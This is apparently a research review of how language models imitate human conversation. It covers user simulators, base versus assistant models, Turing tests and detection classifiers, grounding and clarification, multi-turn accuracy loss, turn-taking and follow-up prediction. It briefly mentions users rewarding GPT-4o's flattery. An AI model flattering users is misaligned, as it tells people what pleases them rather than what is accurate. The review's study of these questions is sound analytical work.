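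$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 0.3125$$

A model that always outputs "Fine, thanks" matches the real reply 50% of the time, so it earns a higher average reward. Rewarding similarity to the real reply therefore has the same problem as the early chatbots, which searched for the single most likely reply. Log-probability avoids this problem because it heavily penalizes a model for ruling out replies that people give.

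### Reasoning before a prediction

The best model in the table reasoned before predicting, but learned from human replies instead of a judge. Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning as a hidden variable. If *t* is a piece of reasoning, or thought, that the model might write after a context *c*, the probability of the real reply *u* is an average over all possible thoughts. They train the model to raise a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

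$$\log \sum_t p(t \mid c)\,p(u \mid c,t) \;\ge\; \sum_t p(t \mid c)\,\log p(u \mid c,t)$$

They wanted to maximize the left side, but found that training on it directly was unstable. The right side is easier to use because it is the average log-probability of the reply after a thought, which they could estimate by sampling just 16 thoughts.

Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts. After one, it gives the real reply a probability of 0.08, and after the other, 0.02. The reply's overall probability is the average of the two, 0.05. The average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 0.04, which is lower than the logarithm of 0.05, as the bound requires. The two sides of the bound are equal only when every thought gives the reply the same probability.

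Training can raise the bound by making the real reply more likely after each thought, or by making the more useful thought more common. If the first thought's share rises from 50% to 75%, the bound rises from log 0.04 to about log 0.057. The model therefore learns to write whatever reasoning helps it predict people, without anyone specifying what good reasoning looks like.

Training on the bound can discourage some reasoning that would produce realistic replies. In the weekend example, a model could imitate people by writing a thought that picks one of the four speaker states at random, then giving one of that state's two replies. Suppose that after each thought, it gives those two replies a probability of 0.485 each and the other six replies 0.005 each. Averaged over the four possible thoughts, every reply has the right probability of ⅛, so the average surprise is 3 bits. But the model picks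 a state before it knows the reply, so it picks the wrong one three-quarters of the time, and the bound counts each wrong guess separately. This raises the average surprise to about 6 bits, so training would discourage the model from guessing the speaker's state.

The bound instead favours thoughts that make good predictions whoever the speaker turns out to be. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, a mother was talking to a sick child, and the reasoning model had her offer to call the doctor and stay at home. The fine-tuned model had her suggest that the child go to the doctor, as if the child could go alone. Any mother would probably avoid that reply, so the reasoning model did not need to guess much about this particular mother.

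The evidence that reasoning helped is uneven. Two annotators each compared 100 replies from every model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and could call a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, 49.75% and 47.25% correspond to 99.5 and 94.5 wins out of 200 judgements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on each figure would be about 7 percentage points if the judgements were independent, but it is probably larger because both annotators saw the same replies.

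The improvement over the original model's 36.5% is more convincing, as is the judge-trained models' failure to win a single comparison. The log-probabilities are better evidence for reasoning than the annotators' preferences, although they come from one small model and one collection of short conversations. A win rate near 50% also does not mean that the model talks like people in general, because the annotators chose the more appropriate reply, and a model that always gave a safe, suitable reply could do well.

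### Base models as simulated people

A base model has already learned to predict human text, so it might be able to imitate people without further training. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their assistant versions. They used conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chats with AI assistants, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also used conversations in which people worked on a task together, from MultiWOZ (restaurant bookings and similar requests) and DialOp (planning a trip). Each model wrote eight possible next turns for each conversation.

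If a model's probabilities match people's, human text and the model's own text come from the same distribution, so the model should predict both equally well on average. The table shows each model's perplexity on both kinds of text for the Reddit conversations.

| Model | Base, human text | Base, own text | Assistant, human text | Assistant, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
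| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the assistants were far too confident. Qwen3-14B's assistant version wrote as if it were choosing among about three options at each step, but predicted people's words only as well as if it were guessing among 86 options. Kang and colleagues describe the base models' two figures as nearly equal, but the base models' own text was less predictable than people's, probably because plain sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token that a person wouldn't. The gap was wider on WildChat, where the Mistral base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on human text and 9.0 on its own.

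Equal perplexities also wouldn't show that a model talks like people, because a model could assign the same perplexity to two very different kinds of text. Kang and colleagues therefore used MAUVE, which converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, groups similar replies, and compares how often human and model replies fall into each group. The score falls when a model gives replies that people rarely give or leaves out replies that they do give. A score of 1 means that the two sets look the same.

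On Reddit and both collections of chats with assistants, nearly all the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the chats. The assistant versions scored between 0.41 and 0.90. On the task conversations, the base models scored only between 0.46 and 0.71. They still beat their assistant versions on the trip-planning conversations, but on MultiWOZ the assistant versions of both Qwen2.5 models did slightly better.

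Kang and colleagues computed MAUVE from the replies alone, without the remarks they answered. If someone shuffled the human replies so that each one followed the wrong remark, the set would still get a perfect score because it would contain the same replies. A MAUVE of 0.97 is therefore strong evidence that a base model's replies are about as varied as people's, but not that each reply fits its conversation.

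The trip-planning conversations give some evidence of how closely the models match people. Each person had a list of private preferences, and people revealed about 0.9 of them per turn. The base models averaged between 0.9 and 1.2, and the assistants between 2.8 and 6.6. When the other speaker opened by asking how it was, one assistant asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Some of the gap between assistants and people comes from phrasing, because the program that counted preferences recognized them more easily in the assistants' turns, which tended to copy the wording of the instructions.

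### An assistant that chooses but doesn't write

Base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what their speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues tried to correct this with what they call a tandem model. A base model writes several possible replies, and an assistant model chooses one. The assistant has to return its choice exactly as written, so it can't rewrite the reply in its own style. LaMDA also chose among its own candidates, but it selected for safe and interesting replies, while the tandem model selects for what a person would plausibly say next.

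Choosing among candidates made the order of events in the restaurant conversations more like that in human ones. Kang and colleagues labelled each turn by its purpose, such as requesting, informing or thanking, and compared sequences of three turns with human sequences. On a scale where 0 means identical, the tandem model's distance from the human sequences was 0.28. The Mistral base model that wrote the candidates scored 0.33 by itself, and Mistral's assistant version scored 0.35.

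The other results were mixed. On Reddit, the same tandem model had a lower MAUVE than its base model (0.93 compared with 0.97). On MultiWOZ it scored much higher than its base model (0.87 compared with 0.67), but another tandem model, which used Qwen3-14B's base version, scored much lower than its own (0.40 compared with 0.71). Tandem replies were also less varied than the base model's on every collection, as expected, since an assistant that always prefers the same kind of candidate narrows the choice. Kang and colleagues' claim that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity is therefore too strong.

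The results show that which model writes the candidates matters more than which model chooses among them. When Qwen3-14B's assistant version both wrote the candidates and chose among them, MAUVE was 0.73 on Reddit and only 0.10 on MultiWOZ.

### Two verdicts on base models

The perplexities that Naous and colleagues report seem to contradict these results. On WildChat, when the models weren't given the user's goal, the Llama 3 base model had a perplexity of 98.29 and its assistant version 26.19. Kang and colleagues tested the slightly newer Llama 3.1 on the same collection and found a lower perplexity for the base model (4.33) than for the assistant (5.30). The two base models are the same size and from the same family, so the more than twentyfold difference between their perplexities probably comes from how the researchers ran their tests.

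One cause may be that the studies used different turns. Naous and colleagues included the first message of each conversation, which a model has to predict with almost no context. Kang and colleagues used only later turns, where the context already contains something the same person wrote.

The format of the conversation may matter even more. Kang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript to continue, with labels such as "User:", which resembles text in their training data. Naous and colleagues trained their own simulators with the special tokens that Llama's assistant versions use to mark turns, but don't state how they presented conversations to the untrained base models. If they used the same tokens, the base models would have been at a disadvantage, because they had not learned what the tokens mean. Their 8-billion-parameter base model also did much worse than a 1-billion-parameter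 base model, which had a perplexity of 37.68. Larger models normally predict text better, so this also suggests that something about the input impaired the larger model's predictions.

Another experiment by Naous and colleagues supports Kang and colleagues. They trained user simulators from base models and from assistants, and the ones that started from a base model predicted users better. Assistant training seems to create habits that are hard to remove with further training.

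It remains unclear how much the extra training on user turns helps. The improvement from 98.29 to 5.60 may overstate the benefit, because a base model given a suitable transcript might have scored much better than 98.29. Naous and colleagues also didn't include base models without this training in their tests of staying in role and ending conversations, and Kang and colleagues didn't test UserLM-8b. A fair comparison would test both kinds of simulator on the same turns, giving each simulator the format that suits it.

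### Fooling people and fooling classifiers

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a model from a person. Kang and colleagues describe one from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) in which judges choosing between a person and a GPT model picked the model as the human about 70% of the time.

A model that judges pick as the human 70% of the time has succeeded if the goal is to fool them. Kang and colleagues object that a model indistinguishable from people would be picked only half the time. Judges who are wrong 70% of the time can tell the two apart but mislabel them. The model must have seemed more human to them than the people did, which suggests that it matched their idea of a person better than it matched actual people.

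In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell a whole discussion written by a language model from a real one. Participants saw a Reddit post with two comment threads of the same length and structure, one of each kind. In 1,205 judgements, 203 participants identified the human thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had.

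Participants mistook the artificial threads for human ones 39% of the time, which the researchers note is more than the 30% traditionally associated with passing a Turing test. But random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the participants could tell the difference to some extent. They also only read the threads and couldn't ask questions.

Bouleimen and colleagues looked at how 58 participants who had been right at least 80% of the time made their choices. Most mentioned style, especially the lack of sarcasm and humour. Others noticed that the artificial commenters agreed with one another too much or explained too much. These participants may just have been luckier than the rest, though. Each person judged about six pairs, and if everyone had a 61% chance of being right each time, about a quarter of all participants would have scored that well, compared with the actual 29%.

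Classifiers were much better at the task than these readers. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and model replies and tested it on other replies. When the models worked from a description of the user, the classifier was always at least 85% accurate. The researchers also tried showing the models examples of the user's writing, retrieving relevant context and fine-tuning the models, and report that detection was still 70% to 80% accurate. Base models were the hardest to detect, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' results, and a much larger model was no more human-like than the small ones.

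The classifier may have succeeded partly because of how the study was set up. The researchers asked the models for one-sentence replies, while people had written theirs without that instruction, and word count was one of the more useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. A reply's toxicity also helped the classifier identify the models on all three platforms. Models that were harder to detect were not always more realistic. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was relatively hard to detect, but its replies differed from human ones on more topics and emotions than most other models' did.

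Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post and chose either the one that the classifier rated most human or the one closest in meaning to the real reply. Choosing for human-likeness made the replies less similar to the real ones. They see this as a conflict between realism and meaning, but part of it follows from the one-to-many property, since a reply can be human-like and still differ from the one a particular person gave.

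The result also depends on the classifier. Naous and colleagues ran UserLM-8b's messages through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which scored them 80 out of 100 on average for being human. Real users' messages scored 90, and messages from assistants playing users scored no more than 3. But Naous and colleagues note that such detectors mainly pick up the style of assistants. A classifier trained on UserLM-8b's own messages, as Pagan and colleagues trained theirs on the models they tested, might detect habits that Pangram misses.

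### One reply and a whole population

A person who reads one conversation can't see how varied a model's replies are. Suppose that in the weekend example, with its eight equally likely replies, a model always says "Quiet, I mostly read." A judge who compares this with a person's reply has no reason to prefer either, so the model passes half the time, which is a perfect result. But if the judge asks ten copies of the model, all ten will give that reply. The chance that ten people would all give the same reply is about one in 134 million.

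A classifier can detect this model from a single reply because it has been trained on many others. It learns that "Quiet, I mostly read" usually comes from the model and that the other seven replies always come from people. It then correctly identifies all of the model's replies and seven out of eight of people's, an accuracy of about 94%. The classifier succeeds because the model gives that reply eight times too often, not because anything is wrong with the reply itself.

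Judges can pick a model as the human more often than they pick a real person if the model's replies vary less than people's do. Suppose judges find half of human replies typical and half odd, and a model gives only typical ones. If judges choose at random between two typical replies but always prefer a typical reply to an odd one, they will pick the model as the human 75% of the time. Kang and colleagues suspect that this is why language models do so well in tests like Jones and Bergen's. A model that imitated a population faithfully would also give some odd replies, so it would lose some of these comparisons.

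Kang and colleagues propose training a classifier to compare sets of replies from people and from a model, so that a lack of variety would reveal which set came from the model. The model would then learn to produce replies that the classifier mistakes for people's, and the classifier would train again on the model's new replies. This training could also protect assistants that learn from simulated users. If an assistant can tell simulated users from real ones, training might improve only how it treats the simulated ones. Kang and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

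A model that always chooses the most typical reply also does poorly on predictive scores such as perplexity, but occasional nonsense hardly affects them. A simulator therefore needs to be tested on both how well it predicts people and what it produces.

Matching a population also does not ensure that a model can imitate a particular member of it. Kang and colleagues point out that language models have trouble imitating a person's lack of knowledge. A model playing a schoolchild was trained on Wikipedia, and may solve a problem that the child could not. Base models can reproduce many common mistakes, but usually make them less often than people do. As one remedy, the researchers are exploring a tandem model in which the supervisor estimates how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the supervisor would accept a reply that uses the fact 30% of the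 time, and otherwise have the base model try again without it.

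## What conversation needs besides a plausible next line

A model can imitate people's replies closely and still be frustrating to talk to. People in a conversation also keep track of what they both know, check that they have understood each other, fix misunderstandings and judge when to speak.

### Common ground

Common ground is what the people in a conversation assume they all know and have accepted. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark and others, who describe conversation as a joint effort to build this shared knowledge turn by turn.

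For a remark to become common ground, the listener has to understand it, and usually shows this by saying something like "I see" or asking a follow-up question that builds on it. A listener who isn't sure can ask for clarification ("Do you mean Sam from work?"), and a speaker who notices a misunderstanding can repair it ("No, I meant my brother").

Follow-ups and clarifications can look alike. One way to tell them apart is to put "OK" in front of the question. "OK, are you happy about the new job?" sounds natural, but "OK, what do you mean?" sounds odd, because "OK" signals an understanding that the speaker doesn't have.

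Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to cook the chicken for dinner, and it answers "About 25 minutes at 200 °C." The answer is fluent, relevant and reasonable for chicken breasts. But the person has a whole bird, which will still be raw inside after 25 minutes. The assistant should have asked whether the chicken was whole or in pieces. If the person had already mentioned buying a whole bird, that fact would have been common ground, and the assistant would not have needed to ask.

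Suppose 70% of people who ask this have pieces and 30% have a whole bird. An immediate answer for pieces is then wrong 30% of the time. If a wrong answer costs the person ten times as much trouble as a question, answering has an expected cost of 3 and asking has a cost of 1. In general, asking is better when:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \times \text{cost of a wrong answer} > \text{cost of asking}$$

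If 95% of people had pieces, the expected loss from answering immediately would be only 0.5, and asking first would be a nuisance. The assistant could also give both cooking times, which works for two possibilities but soon becomes tedious with more.

### How often models check

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write that turn instead. GPT-4 then labelled the human and generated turns. The table shows the percentage of turns of each kind, with the human figure first.

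| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to do any of these things. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checked whether she meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated her on the responsibility.

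The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to the definition, which counted a turn only if it did nothing but acknowledge. A model that wrote "I understand" and then gave advice got no credit. GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the teachers did, but seldom at the same points. Its agreement with people about where to ask them averaged 0.11 across the three collections, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people wouldn't agree perfectly either, since several kinds of reply can suit the same moment.

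Asking the model to check its understanding more often doesn't make it check at the right times. With a prompt meant to encourage such checks, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support turns, far more than people did, but asked for clarification in only 1.2%.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding, but one of their comparisons only partly supports this. After preference training, a version of the Mistral model produced fewer follow-up questions but slightly more acknowledgments and clarifications. For each of the three, its agreement with people about where to use it fell, but by less than the margin of error.

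Such an effect is still plausible because raters, like the users who gave GPT-4o's flattery a thumbs-up, judge a reply before they can know its results. They may therefore prefer an immediate answer about the chicken over a question.

GPT-3.5 is now old, and role-playing a therapist isn't how most people use assistants. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant and helps with bookings.

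| Behaviour | AI assistants | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifications by users | 6% of turns | 3% of turns |
| Clarifications by assistants | 2% of turns | 2% of turns |
| Follow-ups by users for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Repairs by users | 18% of turns | 3% of turns |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% of turns | 5% of turns |

They report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. These ratios compare the models with their own users, who have a different role. For example, "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, and users have more reason than assistants to ask that. Humans in the assistant role clarified as rarely as the models did.

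The repairs are more informative, because users corrected AI assistants six times as often as human ones. Some of this difference could come from the tasks, since booking a restaurant leaves less room for misunderstanding than writing a story or a program. But the AI assistants also gave much longer answers than users had asked for, as one would expect if they were guessing what users wanted instead of asking.

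One problem was also often followed by another. In the ChatGPT logs, users signalled a problem in 12% of their first messages, for example by restating an earlier request. After one such message, the next also signalled a problem 30% of the time. The first misunderstanding may have caused the next, or both may have come from a difficult request.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often don't say everything they want at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models can combine information from several turns. In one of their maths problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That means 8 melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

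In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. Its wrong answer then becomes part of the context for its next reply.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths, running each task ten times. Splitting the requests lowered scores by an average of 39% relative to each model's score on complete requests. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

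Rewording doesn't explain the fall, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when a single message listed all the pieces. The models mostly became less consistent, rather than less able to solve the tasks. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of each model's scores over ten runs. The 90th percentile fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points.

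Low temperatures reduced the variation between runs much less for split requests than for complete ones. At a temperature of 0, the gap between GPT-4o's better and worse runs was 2.8 points when it got the whole request at once, but about 30 when it got the request in pieces. Models can give slightly different outputs even at this temperature, and a small difference in an early reply probably affects everything that follows.

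Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Reminders helped distinguish these problems from simple forgetting. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0 | 86.8 |
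| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In both the second and last rows, the final message contained everything the model needed, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row. The earlier conversation must have hurt its performance.

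In the test, the simulated user revealed at most one piece of the request per turn, even if the assistant asked for several, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem adversarial. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became less reliable when they got the request in just two pieces. The scoring was generous in that an assistant could answer after every turn and got credit for its best attempt, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper. But if it responded to the final piece with a question, it had no further chance to answer.

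Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found an accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Real users may also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in conversations where the user added details, corrected earlier ones and switched to a related task, and did each of these twice. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change this to Brooklyn, then ask to book a table. Each conversation ended with a standard test question whose answer the researchers knew. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved, both when the full request came in one message and when it developed over these conversations.

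| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Even the strongest models lost 16 to 19 points on the maths problems, which were at primary-school level. On software repair, GPT 5.5 and Gemini lost only a few points, and each of the 50 tasks was worth 2 points. GPT 5.1's zero is weak evidence of how well it understood what the user wanted, because it kept running out of the 100 actions it could take per turn, while DeepSeek could take 200.

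These conversations test memory and attention more than clarification. The simulated user usually followed a script, so an assistant's questions could not change what the user said next.

Two other studies found similar losses on questions that need outside knowledge. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question of a conversation and 59.0 on the third. The study didn't test the later questions by themselves, so they may simply be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split questions that require several facts into pieces and gave models a search system. Search improved the answers but didn't remove the loss, partly because the system found different documents when a question came in pieces.

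### Knowing when to speak

In spoken conversation, a good reply can come at the wrong time. Linguists use the term "transition relevance place" for a point where another speaker could take over. Listeners often anticipate these points. *Guidelines for creating man-machine multimodal interfaces* (2019) gives the example of someone asking "How far is the next gas station?" The listener can tell from the first syllable of "station" that the question is about to end. The same paper cites evidence that people need over 600 milliseconds to plan even a very short turn, although the average gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds. Listeners must therefore start planning before the speaker has finished.

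*Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, a 2024 paper from Tufts University, tested whether language models could find the places in transcripts of conversation where a listener could start speaking. It reports that the models did far worse than people who had listened to the talk as it happened.

The result was surprising because the words seem to contain most of the information needed to find the right moments to speak. According to Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job*, people who heard the words in a monotone found most of these moments, while people who heard only the melody and rhythm of speech could not find them. The researchers blamed training data that contained little unscripted talk, though they also thought better prompts might help. One of them, Vasanth Sarathy, suspected that next-word prediction misses context from deeper in the conversation.

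That experiment is now dated in one important respect, because it used text models that never had to speak. Many voice assistants of the time waited for silence before replying. A system that waits for 700 milliseconds of silence leaves a gap more than three times as long as the human average, and it still interrupts anyone who pauses for a second to think. Shortening the wait makes replies faster but interruptions more frequent.

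In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live, a full-duplex speech model, which can listen while it talks. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that the model decides several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It can also say "mhmm" without taking the turn. It passes questions that need careful reasoning to GPT-5.5 and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. OpenAI says people preferred the main version to its previous voice mode 75.7% of the time. In September, OpenAI made the model available to other developers, as described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

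OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how close the timing is to a person's. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests four situations. The system should take the turn when the user finishes or interrupts it, but not when the user only pauses or when a short signal from the system, such as "mhm", would be enough. A system that started talking at every opportunity would pass only half of these tests.

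*TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems for detecting turn endings and interruptions. Voice activity projection, which predicts who will be speaking in the next few moments, performed best. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a typical delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a typical delay of 994 milliseconds. These percentages don't account for false alarms, such as mistaking a pause for an ending.

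The right timing also depends on the situation. A long silence after bad news may be kind, but the same silence on a support line suggests the call has dropped. *DuplexGen* (2026) warns that a model trained only on conversations between people may learn their general timing but not the norms of a particular situation.

### Writing the user's next turn

A model that understands how its answer will affect a conversation should be able to predict a sensible reaction to that answer. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this on 11 open-weight models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. After a model answered a question, the software opened a new user turn and let the same model continue. Unlike a user simulator, the model was not instructed to play a role.

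Another language model judged whether the new turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to the question and answer. "Complete your answer" would count after an answer that broke off, but a copy of the original question would not. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows results on maths problems for some of the Qwen3.5 models. The last two columns give the percentage of genuine follow-ups when the software always chose the most likely token and when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

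| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved | Follow-ups, likeliest token | Follow-ups, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Larger models solved more problems, but they weren't consistently better at writing the user's reaction. With sampling, the smallest model wrote four times as many follow-ups as the 122-billion-parameter one. Other model families also showed no clear link between accuracy and the number of follow-ups.

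The near-zero scores without sampling may have the same cause as the dull replies of early chatbots, since people can react to an answer in many ways but there is only one exact copy of the question. Qwen models copied or restated the earlier prompt in 78.5% of their turns. Even with sampling, most of their turns weren't follow-ups, so the decoding method explains only part of the result.

The models failed in different ways. The two gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often began planning another answer. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the ends of answers to maths problems, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55%, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still produced none. GLM-4.7 could evidently react to an answer when there was something obvious to react to.

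After a complete, correct answer to an exam question, a real person might well leave or ask another question. The test counts a new question as a failure and includes no human rate on exam questions for comparison. On real health conversations, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters wrote genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% on two of the standard benchmarks. A low score on exam questions may therefore partly reflect how little there is to follow up on.

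Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained this small model to be a better assistant over several turns. They didn't train it to write user turns.

| Training | Maths problems solved | Follow-ups, expert questions | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 62.9% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitating good conversations | 40.3% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Rewards for how conversations went | 67.4% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

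Both kinds of training made the model better at anticipating a reaction. Imitation improved follow-ups more but made the model much worse at maths, while training on rewards slightly improved its maths. The result comes from one small model with limited training, but it shows that follow-ups can improve without direct practice at writing them.

### Prediction and participation

Some critics doubt that any amount of this training could make a language model a real participant in conversation. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together. They say developers assume that a language is complete and stable and that text can capture everything essential about it. But a transcript usually omits gestures and tone, and it can't include what people chose not to say.

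Birhane and McGann argue that an utterance is always incomplete by itself, because a speaker makes it in response to someone or in anticipation of a reply. Speakers also have bodies, needs and relationships that a conversation can help or harm. At a job interview, for example, a careless remark can cost someone the job. Birhane and McGann call this vulnerability precariousness and argue that language models lack it. They connect their argument to earlier work by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who questioned whether a model that learns from the form of language also learns its meaning.

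People who expect more from prediction can reply that what speakers want affects what they say, so a model has to use any evidence of their aims in the conversation to predict their next turn well. In the chicken example, a mention of six dinner guests makes a whole bird more likely, and a model that uses this will better predict the person's next message. Gandhi and colleagues' reasoning model, which had a mother offer to stay home with her sick child, is another example.

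Besides finished answers, transcripts also include misunderstandings and the turns in which people cleared them up. In 2015, Vinyals and Le's helpdesk chatbot, trained with ordinary next-token prediction, asked users about their operating system, presumably because the technicians in its data did. A model can therefore learn from text what a clarifying question looks like and when people tend to ask one.

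It is less clear whether text can teach a model when it should ask a question. A model that perfectly predicted kitchen conversations would reproduce people's failures to ask about the chicken when they should have. It would also learn from the consequences of other people's replies, not its own. Training on live interaction can fill this gap by rewarding replies based on how the conversation turns out. A question about the chicken is then rewarded if it saves the dinner, even if a rater would have preferred an immediate answer.

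The results on each side are mixed. Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that training on whole conversations can help, and full-duplex speech models have overcome some of the limits that the Tufts researchers described. The drop in accuracy when a request is split across messages counts against the idea that general capability will be enough. GPT 5.5 can solve almost every primary-school maths problem given in one message, but it fails nearly a fifth of them when the details arrive and change over several turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues also cite research in which artificial agents learned to model their partners only when their environment made it worthwhile.

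None of these experiments measures whether a model has intentions or a stake in the conversation. Birhane and McGann's claim is about what it takes to be a speaker, so an assistant could ask all the right questions without refuting it. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict how often future assistants will misunderstand people. The claim matters more for deciding who is responsible when an assistant causes harm. If cooking advice from an assistant makes a family ill, the assistant can apologise and give better advice next time, but only people, such as its developers, can be held to account.
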